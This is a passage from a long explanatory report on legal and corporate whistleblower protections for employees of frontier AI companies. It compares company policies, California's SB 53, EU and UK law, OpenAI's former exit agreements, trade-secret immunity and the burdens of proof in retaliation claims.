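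The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit, reviewed OpenAI's shorter 2024 policy and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. One complaint had been that the legal team, whose duty is to defend the company, had too large a role, which Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* called a major conflict of interest. OpenAI has now put its compliance staff in charge, but AIWI could not tell how independent they are of the lawyers and executives.

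AIWI also found that the policy did not explicitly commit OpenAI to several things SB 53 requires, including ongoing monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, though OpenAI may do them anyway. More fundamentally, a company policy does not normally give employees rights they can enforce in court. Most American technology workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and AIWI warns that their contracts usually preserve this. A contractor whom OpenAI dropped for reporting a danger could point to a broken promise but might have no legal claim.

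Anthropic's published policy is narrower, covering only suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Anthropic leaves other misconduct to policies it had not published by December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy is written for employees and board members but seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel too. Anonymous reports go through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about that officer's own behaviour go to the president instead.

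Anthropic's arrangement sends reports to someone who understands the commitments and has the standing to enforce them. But an employee who thinks the company skipped a test may be complaining to the executive responsible for making sure it ran. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with the policy and to have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly done. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two further channels, an emergency system for incidents of harmful use and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

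The other companies offer less to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked Google DeepMind for its policy. The company pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said it also had several internal policies, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called the quality of Meta's policy "reasonable" but said Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of an incident, but does not explain how employees would escalate anything or what would protect them.

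| Company | Who may use the policy | Who handles a report | What the company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Compliance staff, with investigators for misconduct and experts for safety concerns | No retaliation, even for going to outside authorities; target dates for misconduct reports |
| Anthropic (breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy only) | Employees, board members and apparently some outside partners | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer | No retaliation; monitoring and reviews of compliance |
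| Google DeepMind | Google's workforce, under its code of conduct | Set out in internal policies | No retaliation, under the code; further details are internal |
| Meta | No full policy published by January 2026 | Not published | Not published |
| xAI | No full policy published by January 2026 | Not published | Not published |

### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI has campaigned about the gaps in the table since July 2025, with more than 35 signatories. *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, grades six developers only on openness, not on the quality of their policies. All six had disclosed that they had a policy. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had published its policy, after a scandal over its exit agreements. Anthropic published its own in December 2025, but Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not published theirs. None of the six had published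 figures on how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them.

AIWI argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy does a company no harm, because the policy contains no trade secrets. It also points out that companies in other industries go further. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that one developer, which it does not name, responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

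More worryingly, AIWI says that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors it interviewed at frontier developers were unaware of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey reported feeling uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. According to a former insider, managers were automatically notified when anyone took the training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI campaigns on this subject, and the people who talk to it may be unusually distrustful, so these accounts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But companies have good reason to publish their policies online, where a new employee who is afraid to ask could read them anonymously.

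SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring frontier developers to tell covered employees their rights, either through a notice displayed at work or in writing every year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, goes a little further. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the code's examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and publishing it on the company's website. xAI and Google have both signed the relevant chapter, but because publication is only an example, they can argue that they comply without publishing their policies.

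### State and federal officials

An employee in California can report to the government without telling the company first. Section 1102.5 protects reports of lawbreaking to any "government or law enforcement agency", and SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's Attorney General or to "a federal authority". These employees can use a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs.

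The Attorney General's powers depend on the kind of report. If an employee shows that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. LawAI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk at a company that has broken no law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the act allows the office to pass the report to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. So the office may only be able to forward a warning of catastrophe, the kind of report for which the legislature created the new protection.

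The state's Office of Emergency Services is in a weaker position. It collects the reports of critical safety incidents that companies must file, and it must also let members of the public report incidents. It must review the companies' reports, but may choose whether to review the public's. LawAI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change its conduct. SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk to this office, though any employee can report a breach of law to it under section 1102.5. Illinois has avoided this problem in SB 315, a similar act that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Covered employees there will be able to report to the state's emergency management agency as well as its Attorney General, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

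Officials also need to understand what they are told. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier laboratory was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They give no number of respondents, and Koch founded AIWI, so the result should not be taken as representative. The worry is still reasonable, because an official who receives the engineer's report has to know what model weights are and judge whether the contractors' accounts could copy them, before somebody uses the accounts to do so. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office has said it is hiring an AI expert. One expert would be a small start for an office that oversees several of the world's largest developers.

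The law also does not guarantee that reports made through official channels stay confidential. California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law, but LawAI notes that SB 53 does not require the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to accept anonymous reports or to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. The company's own channel gives employees a firmer guarantee of confidentiality.

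SB 53 does not define "a federal authority". LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress, which would leave a covered employee unprotected when reporting a catastrophic risk to a senator on the relevant committee. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly protects reports to members of Congress, but only reports of fraud and securities violations. S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, would extend that protection to reports about AI.

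According to LawAI, no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. That is still true of the risks as SB 53 defines them, but the federal government can now do more than this suggests. The Future of Life Institute recounts that in June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Officials who can halt a released model for that reason would presumably also care about an unreleased one that foreign spies could copy. The engineer might therefore do better to tell a federal agency than the state, at least if the danger is theft by another country. The employee with the skipped test has no similarly obvious place to report it.

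The Securities and Exchange Commission can investigate a company that has misled investors about its safety or security. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the commission and the Justice Department have been bringing fewer cases and whistleblowers have been receiving smaller awards, but that regulators still treat conduct involving AI as a priority.

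### The European Union and its AI Office

The EU has one general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937, which each member state has put into its national law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, financial services and privacy, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. An employee can also report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will.

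The directive covers many more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders, volunteers, former employees, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. LawAI thinks SB 53's failure to protect family members deters whistleblowing in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and say what they have done about it within a further three months, which is slower than SB 53's monthly updates. Member states must encourage people to report internally first where that is safe and likely to work, but a whistleblower can go straight to an authority and keep full protection.

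Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the directive to breaches of that act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models. The office had opened an online reporting tool the previous November. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and has a secure inbox through which the office's staff can ask questions and send updates. In the tool's first eight months, before Article 87 took effect, people who used it were protected only if their report also concerned a field the directive already covered.

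The AI Office can now act on a report by demanding documents, evaluating a model itself, restricting the model's sale in the EU, or fining the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

European law also gives the engineer with the exposed weights something definite to report. The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. METR explains that developers who sign the code of practice must at least protect those models against insiders and against outside attackers other than states. Contractors' accounts that can copy the weights look like a failure to do so, and the engineer would not have to estimate how many people might die if the weights were stolen. However, the engineer's model is unreleased, and the act's definition of a general-purpose model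 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so the company could argue that the act did not yet apply. The employee who reports the skipped test would not face that objection, because the company has already released the model and the act requires developers to evaluate models of this kind.

These protections mainly help people who work in Europe. METR says that employees whose contracts are governed by EU law can enforce the directive's protections. Ganz and Koch suggest that Americans might take their concerns to the AI Office if they have no expert authority at home. The tool would accept their reports, but American law might not protect them for sending one. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign governments. Section 1102.5 does not say that the "government" agency must be American, but it covers only breaches of American law.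 An engineer in San Francisco who reported to the AI Office would therefore be relying on a court to interpret California's statutes broadly.

### The press and the public

American law gives an employee of a private company very little protection for going to a journalist. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is extreme and imminent. Section 1102.5 lists only public bodies and people inside the company as recipients, and New York's section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states held that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors whom Boeing had fired for speaking to a newspaper. The court reasoned that Congress had listed the permitted recipients and had not included the press.

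Illinois may be an exception. METR points out that SB 315 amends the state's general whistleblower law to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of a breach of the new act, and that the amendment does not say who must receive the report. It may therefore protect a disclosure to the press. No court can have ruled on this yet, since the act does not take effect until January, so the first employee to rely on it would be taking a risk.

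The EU directive does protect some public disclosures. Article 15 requires one of the following:

1. The whistleblower first reported to an authority, with or without reporting to the company beforehand, and nobody took appropriate action in the time allowed. This is normally three months, though an authority can take up to six in justified cases.
2. The whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
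3. The whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe that going to an authority would risk retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or because the authority is itself involved.

OpenAI's policy summarises these conditions for its European staff but slightly misstates the first, in a way that could hurt them. It says public disclosure may be protected if the employee reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and got no appropriate action. Under the directive, reporting only to the company is not enough. An employee who reported a skipped test to OpenAI, waited three months and then called a newspaper would not meet the first condition. They would have to argue that skipping the test created an imminent danger or that reporting to the authorities would not have helped.

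The engineer could make a better case for going public at once, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. But an article saying that a company's contractors can copy its newest model would also alert thieves. A journalist can only embarrass the company into closing the accounts, and someone else may try them first. Publicity suits the skipped test better, because the public can learn that a company broke its promise without learning anything that helps an attacker, and customers can decide whether to keep using the model.

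### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, where the EU directive does not apply. The UK's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many agency staff and contractors, who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a danger to any individual's health or safety. A DeepMind researcher can therefore be protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law and would harm only one person, while SB 53 would not protect such a report.

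The conditions become stricter as the report moves further from the employer. Telling the employer requires only the basic reasonable belief. A worker who tells a "prescribed person", a regulator or other body that the government has listed for the purpose, must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's responsibilities. A worker who goes to the press must also not be acting for personal gain, and going public must be reasonable in the circumstances. Usually the worker must also have already reported the matter, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence, although the law relaxes this requirement for exceptionally serious wrongdoing.

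The middle step is the difficult one for AI workers. Most of the listed bodies regulate a particular field, such as the Information Commissioner for personal data. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, has the expertise to understand a warning about one, but it is a research organisation, not a regulator. Unless ministers add it to the list, a worker who wants to tell it must generally meet conditions designed for disclosures to newspapers. Some companies have partly filled this gap with their own policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave three of eight developers full marks for protecting staff who report risks to official AI safety bodies such as the AI Security Institute, and gave the other five zero.

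### Whether to tell the company first

Companies have good reasons for wanting to hear of a problem first. They can fix it fastest. They also have the background to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding, which is the reason OpenAI gives for preferring to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work. And a report that stays inside the company cannot leak to a thief or a competitor.

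There is some evidence that internal reporting works. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may not have caused this, since a well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and break fewer laws. But the study suggests that a large number of complaints is not a bad sign.

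The argument against reporting internally is that the company's managers may have caused the danger or knowingly accepted it, and they also decide on promotions and dismissals. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to be wary of internal channels, particularly those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest and need not pass a complaint to the government. AIWI supports this warning with figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, in which about 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases had first reported internally.

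A high share of people who reported internally is to be expected among the victims of retaliation, because about 75% of those who received awards from the programme in 2021 had also raised the matter internally first, and a company cannot punish someone for a report it has never heard of. The figures do show that telling the company reveals who is complaining, and that an employee should know the legal position before doing it. METR and AIWI both recommend speaking to a lawyer first, and several organisations offer AI workers free advice or help with legal fees.

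California and the EU let employees choose whether to report to their employer or a public body first. New York generally protects a report to a public body only if the employee first made a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and gave the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. Exceptions include an imminent and serious danger, a likely cover-up, and cases where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act.

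California's approach is better suited to AI companies. An employee usually has a fair idea of whether managers are unaware of a danger or have accepted it, which a legislature cannot know in advance. New York allows for this with exceptions, but the employee has to prove afterwards that one of them applied. The engineer with the exposed weights should be protected on this point even in New York, because the engineer told the managers and they chose to launch the model first.

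## Confidentiality agreements, trade secrets and dangerous information

Even when an official is authorised to receive a report, an employee may have signed a contract that seems to forbid making it. AI company employees normally agree to keep the company's information confidential, and some have agreed on leaving never to criticise it. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a frontier developer can use a broad non-disclosure agreement to make a whistleblower statute ineffective, unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable.

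"Neutralise" may overstate what would happen in court, since judges sometimes refuse to enforce contracts that hide lawbreaking from the government. But the employee has to decide whether to speak before any judge has read the contract, so even an unenforceable contract can silence a conscientious person. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and founded METR, signed an exit agreement and later understood from legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. She could not recall ever worrying about a financial penalty, but she thought that signing had probably affected her because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements, so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

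### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox the terms of an agreement that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

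A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise an employer, which is different from a promise to keep secrets. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that OpenAI's terms would have stopped former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of publicly known facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The paperwork and his exchanges with the company made it clear that he would lose his equity within 60 days if he did not sign it. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity's value at nearly $2 million. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak mattered more, and he told OpenAI that he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical.

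After Vox published its report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a blog post that collects statements from the time, reports that he also said he had not known about the clause. Vox then published leaked company documents, dated April 2023, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Business Insider reported that they bore Altman's signature, though he may have signed them without studying the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, stated in an April 2025 court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported one side in Elon Musk's lawsuit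 against OpenAI.

In a memo to former employees on 23 May 2024, quoted by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI said that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed. Quartz reported that the company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the release covered a majority of past employees.

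Some former employees received an email releasing them from the agreement outright, while others learned only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" it, which is a weaker promise. One former employee, Jeremy Schlatter, noticed that he was now free to criticise OpenAI but still had to conceal that he had ever been forbidden to, so he asked for permission before mentioning the earlier restriction.

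OpenAI also kept some control over how much former employees could get for their equity. CNBC reported that in at least two share sales, former employees could sell only $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. Former employees were still bound by confidentiality. Barnes observed that any criticism based on what an employee saw inside the company would break the non-disclosure terms anyway, so the non-disparagement clause had mattered only for criticism based on public information. The company's reversal therefore let former employees criticize OpenAI without letting them disclose confidential evidence.

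### The complaint to the SEC

The dispute next reached the Securities and Exchange Commission. A letter to its chair dated 1 July 2024 asked the agency to act against OpenAI's agreements and referred to a formal complaint. It was sent on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

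This complaint concerned reports to the government rather than public criticism. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, it alleged that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required employees to get the company's approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them give up government whistleblower awards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

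Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for copies of any revised agreements. He also asked how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. That was a good question, because a rule requiring approval can deter employees from reporting even if the company never refuses anyone, since asking reveals the plan to report. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the complaint.

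### What the law already overrides

SEC Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information connected with legal representation, so a company's lawyers generally cannot use it to pass on a client's confidences.

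A contract's wording can break the rule even if it has never deterred anyone. In the first case, the engineering company KBR had warned witnesses in internal investigations that it might discipline them for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of no one whom this had deterred, but KBR paid $130,000, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a page by the whistleblower's law firm. That sum is small for a frontier developer, though J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients. Some lawyers question whether Congress gave the SEC the power to make the rule. National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024) found one decision, from a federal court in New York, which rejected the challenge.

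The rule's main limit is that it covers only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations. It would protect an employee who told SEC staff that a company had misled investors about how it guarded its model weights, but it would not prevent a contract from forbidding employees to warn California's Attorney General of a catastrophe.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers more officials. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, which describes model weights and much of what surrounds them. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, where the act's immunity now appears in section 1833(b), nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing such a secret in either of these ways:

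- in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law";
- in a document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

The immunity also covers contractors and consultants, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements or refer in them to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees under the federal act from an employee it failed to notify.

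The federal immunity applies to reports of a "violation of law", so it may not protect a covered employee who reveals a trade secret when reporting a catastrophic risk that breaks no rule. It also does not extend to foreign officials, so it would not protect an employee who sent the same secret to the EU's AI Office. The immunity is a defence only to claims under trade-secret law, so a company could still dismiss the employee or try to sue for breach of contract.

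California's act goes further for the people it covers. *California § 1107.1* (2025) prohibits a frontier developer from making or enforcing a contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's transparency rules, to the recipients the act lists. It also prohibits the developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5.

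Everyone else has to rely on section 1102.5 itself, which also forbids policies that stop employees reporting lawbreaking. But that section does not apply to an employer's rules for keeping trade secrets confidential, or to action against employees who break them. SB 53's own protection for covered employees contains no such exception. An engineer who is not a covered employee could therefore report a breach of a safety framework to the Attorney General with federal immunity from a trade-secret suit, but the company could still argue that it was entitled to dismiss the engineer for disclosing trade secrets. How a court would reconcile the two laws is uncertain. The safest course for such an employee is to report the breach with as little technical detail as possible.

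The sponsors of S. 1792, the federal AI whistleblower bill, cited the chilling effect of severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for introducing it, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Under the U.S. Senate text, no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive the rights and remedies the bill creates. An employer could not require a worker to go to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court, before seeking those remedies. Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar clause for reports of fraud at listed companies. SB 53 has none, so a developer might be able to move a covered employee's claim from open court to arbitration.

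Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) judge in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill already does most of what a strong law should, but they propose amendments in five areas, including penalties. The bill has another gap involving trade secrets, because it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. An employee could use it to report a security lapse that breaks no law, but the existing immunity for disclosing trade secrets applies only when a violation of law is suspected. A company might therefore argue that the report was an unlawful disclosure, which the bill did not protect. Congress could prevent that argument by extending the immunity to every report the bill covers.

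None of these four measures protects an employee who gives confidential information to a journalist. An employee who only wanted to warn people would be difficult to prosecute for theft of trade secrets, because the crime requires an intention to economically benefit someone other than the owner. But the company could sue the employee and, in most cases, dismiss them.

### When disclosure is dangerous

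There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. In his reply to the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form. But he thought the letter's proposals would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged they should, and he warned that releasing a frontier laboratory's confidential information could be "outright dangerous" even when the employee meant well.

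Disclosing confidential information can help people cause harm. A leaked design document could give someone who has stolen a model's weights the architecture needed to run them. Attackers who read about a security weakness know where to attack until someone fixes it. Someone who reads that a model can help with a particular step in making a pathogen learns which model to use and what to ask. If the employee later discovers that the danger was smaller than it looked, they cannot take the information back.

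The risk grows with the number of people who could make this mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When each member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most convinced that acting is right, even if all the others correctly think it is a mistake. If a company let each of its thousands of employees publish its secrets in an emergency, it would need all of them to judge emergencies well.

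Achiam had a second objection, which applies even to employees with excellent judgement. If product teams thought safety researchers might later denounce a launch in public, the teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings, and the people best able to notice a danger would see less. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had sought her views on launches, knowing she might delay them, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience suggests that a company can welcome dissent, but she was describing objections raised inside it, and colleagues might treat someone who had gone to a newspaper differently.

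These arguments are strong against unlimited publication, but they do not support OpenAI's former exit terms, which restricted opinions based on public facts, or a rule requiring staff to get approval before speaking to the government. Achiam suggested a narrower policy that would protect discussion of risk that disclosed no confidential material. That would have made many former employees less afraid to criticise the company, but it would not help the engineer in the exposed-weights case, because the weakness is confidential.

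Limiting who may receive a report answers much of the objection. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that lawmakers can design protections that do not violate trade secrets. OnLabor prefers S. 1792 to California's act partly because it would protect more workers while respecting employers' legitimate interests. American intelligence agencies offer a precedent, since their employees handle secrets at least as dangerous as an AI company's. A 1998 law lets those employees report misconduct to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees without making the secrets public.

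Redaction also helps. California's SB 53 generally requires a developer that redacts its published safety documents to describe what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. A whistleblower's lawyer could similarly begin by telling an official what has gone wrong, then supply the technical details later if the official needs them. This works very well for a skipped test, because the employee can prove the omission without revealing what the model can do. It works badly when the employee is reporting that a model has a dangerous new ability, since the evidence itself may be too dangerous to circulate.

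The weakest reply is that government channels are secure. California's act requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect developers' reports on the internal use of their models from unauthorised access, and to limit access to staff who need to know. It places no matching requirement on the Attorney General for reports from employees. Employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, but that does not prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. S. 1792 also sets no standard for how officials should store the reports they receive. An office that collects detailed accounts of how to steal from several AI companies would be a valuable target, and lawmakers who want employees to use official channels should fund the security of those channels.

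It is harder to say what should happen if officials receive a serious warning and do nothing. American law, unlike EU law, mostly leaves an employee who then warns the public to face the consequences of breaking the contract. A better rule would protect employees who warn the public of a danger once officials have had a fair chance to act, but not those who publish technical details that would help someone cause harm. Some employees would still misjudge the danger, which would embarrass the company and perhaps delay a launch, but that is much less harm than Achiam feared.

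### What the engineer may take and show

The engineer who found the exposed weights should first compare the contractors' access with what the company promised about unreleased weights in its published safety framework. If the access contradicts the framework, the engineer can report a suspected violation of law, and the federal immunity for trade secrets becomes available. If the framework is too vague to show a contradiction, the immunity is doubtful, and the engineer should see a lawyer before telling an official any secrets.

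Taking documents is riskier than describing them. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), an employee had copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's files while preparing to report fraud. The federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the company's claim that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. The court left open whether whistleblowers might sometimes have a defence, but said they would need to show why removing those particular documents was reasonably necessary.

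The trade-secret immunity does not guarantee an early end to a lawsuit either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took boxes of documents from his office and gave them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the company's claim because he had not yet established the facts that would entitle him to immunity. According to Winston & Strawn, a court in Pennsylvania granted the immunity for the first time two years later, to a dismissed manager who had kept company documents. But she had disclosed them to her own lawyer under a court order, so the decision is of limited help to someone acting alone.

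How the engineer obtains the evidence also matters. Under the U.S. Code, the immunity does not excuse "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person does not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they are entitled to look up. Reading access logs that are part of the job should therefore not be a federal hacking offence, whatever the engineer plans to do with them, but logging in through a contractor's account to prove that the copying works could well be.

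| Material | To a lawyer or an American official, in confidence | To a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's own account of the problem, without the method of copying | Yes, to report a suspected breach of law | Unprotected, and it may alert thieves |
| Messages in which managers postponed the repair | Probably, if the engineer received them at work and takes only those | Unprotected |
| Access settings and logs | Only the few entries that show the problem | Unprotected, and they could guide a thief |
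| Step-by-step instructions for copying the weights | Only if an official needs them and can receive them securely | No |
| The weights, or any part of them | No; the report does not require them | No |

The engineer can avoid most of these risks by writing down which records exist, who holds them and what dates they cover. An investigator with legal powers can then demand the records from the company, so the engineer doesn't need to keep log files on a home computer, where they would be easier to steal than at work.

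A contractor who noticed the same accounts could make the same confidential report of a suspected violation and have the same immunity from a trade-secret suit. But SB 53 would not stop the company from ending the contract over the report.

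## Proving retaliation and what a worker can recover

Laws against retaliation rarely prevent a dismissal. They give the worker a claim afterwards, often after months without pay, and the worker then has to show why the company acted. Suppose the engineer with the exposed weights reports the exposure to California's Attorney General as a breach of the company's safety framework, and six weeks later the company dismisses the engineer, citing poor performance.

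### The steps of a claim

The engineer would have to establish four things:

1. a protected disclosure, which means that the engineer, the subject and the recipient all qualified;
2. knowledge, which means that the people behind the dismissal knew or suspected that the engineer had made the report;
3. harm, such as dismissal, demotion or a threat;
4. a causal link between the report and the harm.

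If the engineer proves all four, the company can still win by proving that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

A reporting channel that hides the engineer's identity makes the second step harder, because a manager can more easily say that nobody knew who had complained. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, reduces this problem by also forbidding retaliation based on an employer's belief that an employee has reported something or may do so. The engineer could therefore rely on a message in which a manager guessed who had made the report.

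### Contributing factors and clear evidence

In many employment disputes, the worker must prove that the employer would not have acted without the protected conduct. The main whistleblower laws that could apply to AI companies use an easier test. The worker has to prove only that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the decision, even if there were other reasons. The worker must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not.

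The burden then moves to the employer. Under the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". Courts usually explain this standard as requiring evidence that makes something highly probable, which is well above 50% but has no exact figure.

The difference can decide a case. Suppose a judge is sure that the report influenced the engineer's manager, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the engineer would have been dismissed for poor performance anyway. The engineer would lose under the but-for test but win under the contributing-factor test, because the company would have to show that dismissal was highly probable even without the report, and 60% is not enough.

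Section 1102.6 sets the same two burdens for lawsuits under section 1102.5. It was already in the 2005 code reproduced by Justia, but courts disagreed for years about whether to apply it or an older test borrowed from discrimination law. The California Supreme Court settled the question in favor of section 1102.6 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide for employers. Lawson, who sold paint, said that his manager had told him to mistint slow-selling cans so that the company would not have to buy them back from a retailer. He reported this to an ethics hotline. The company said it had dismissed him for poor sales. Under the older test, Lawson would have had to show that this explanation was a pretext. After the ruling, he could win even if his sales were poor, as long as his report also contributed to the dismissal.

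In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the same words in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Trevor Murray wrote research for investors at the bank UBS and had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant it. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, while it was in financial difficulty. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jurors that Murray needed to prove "retaliatory intent".

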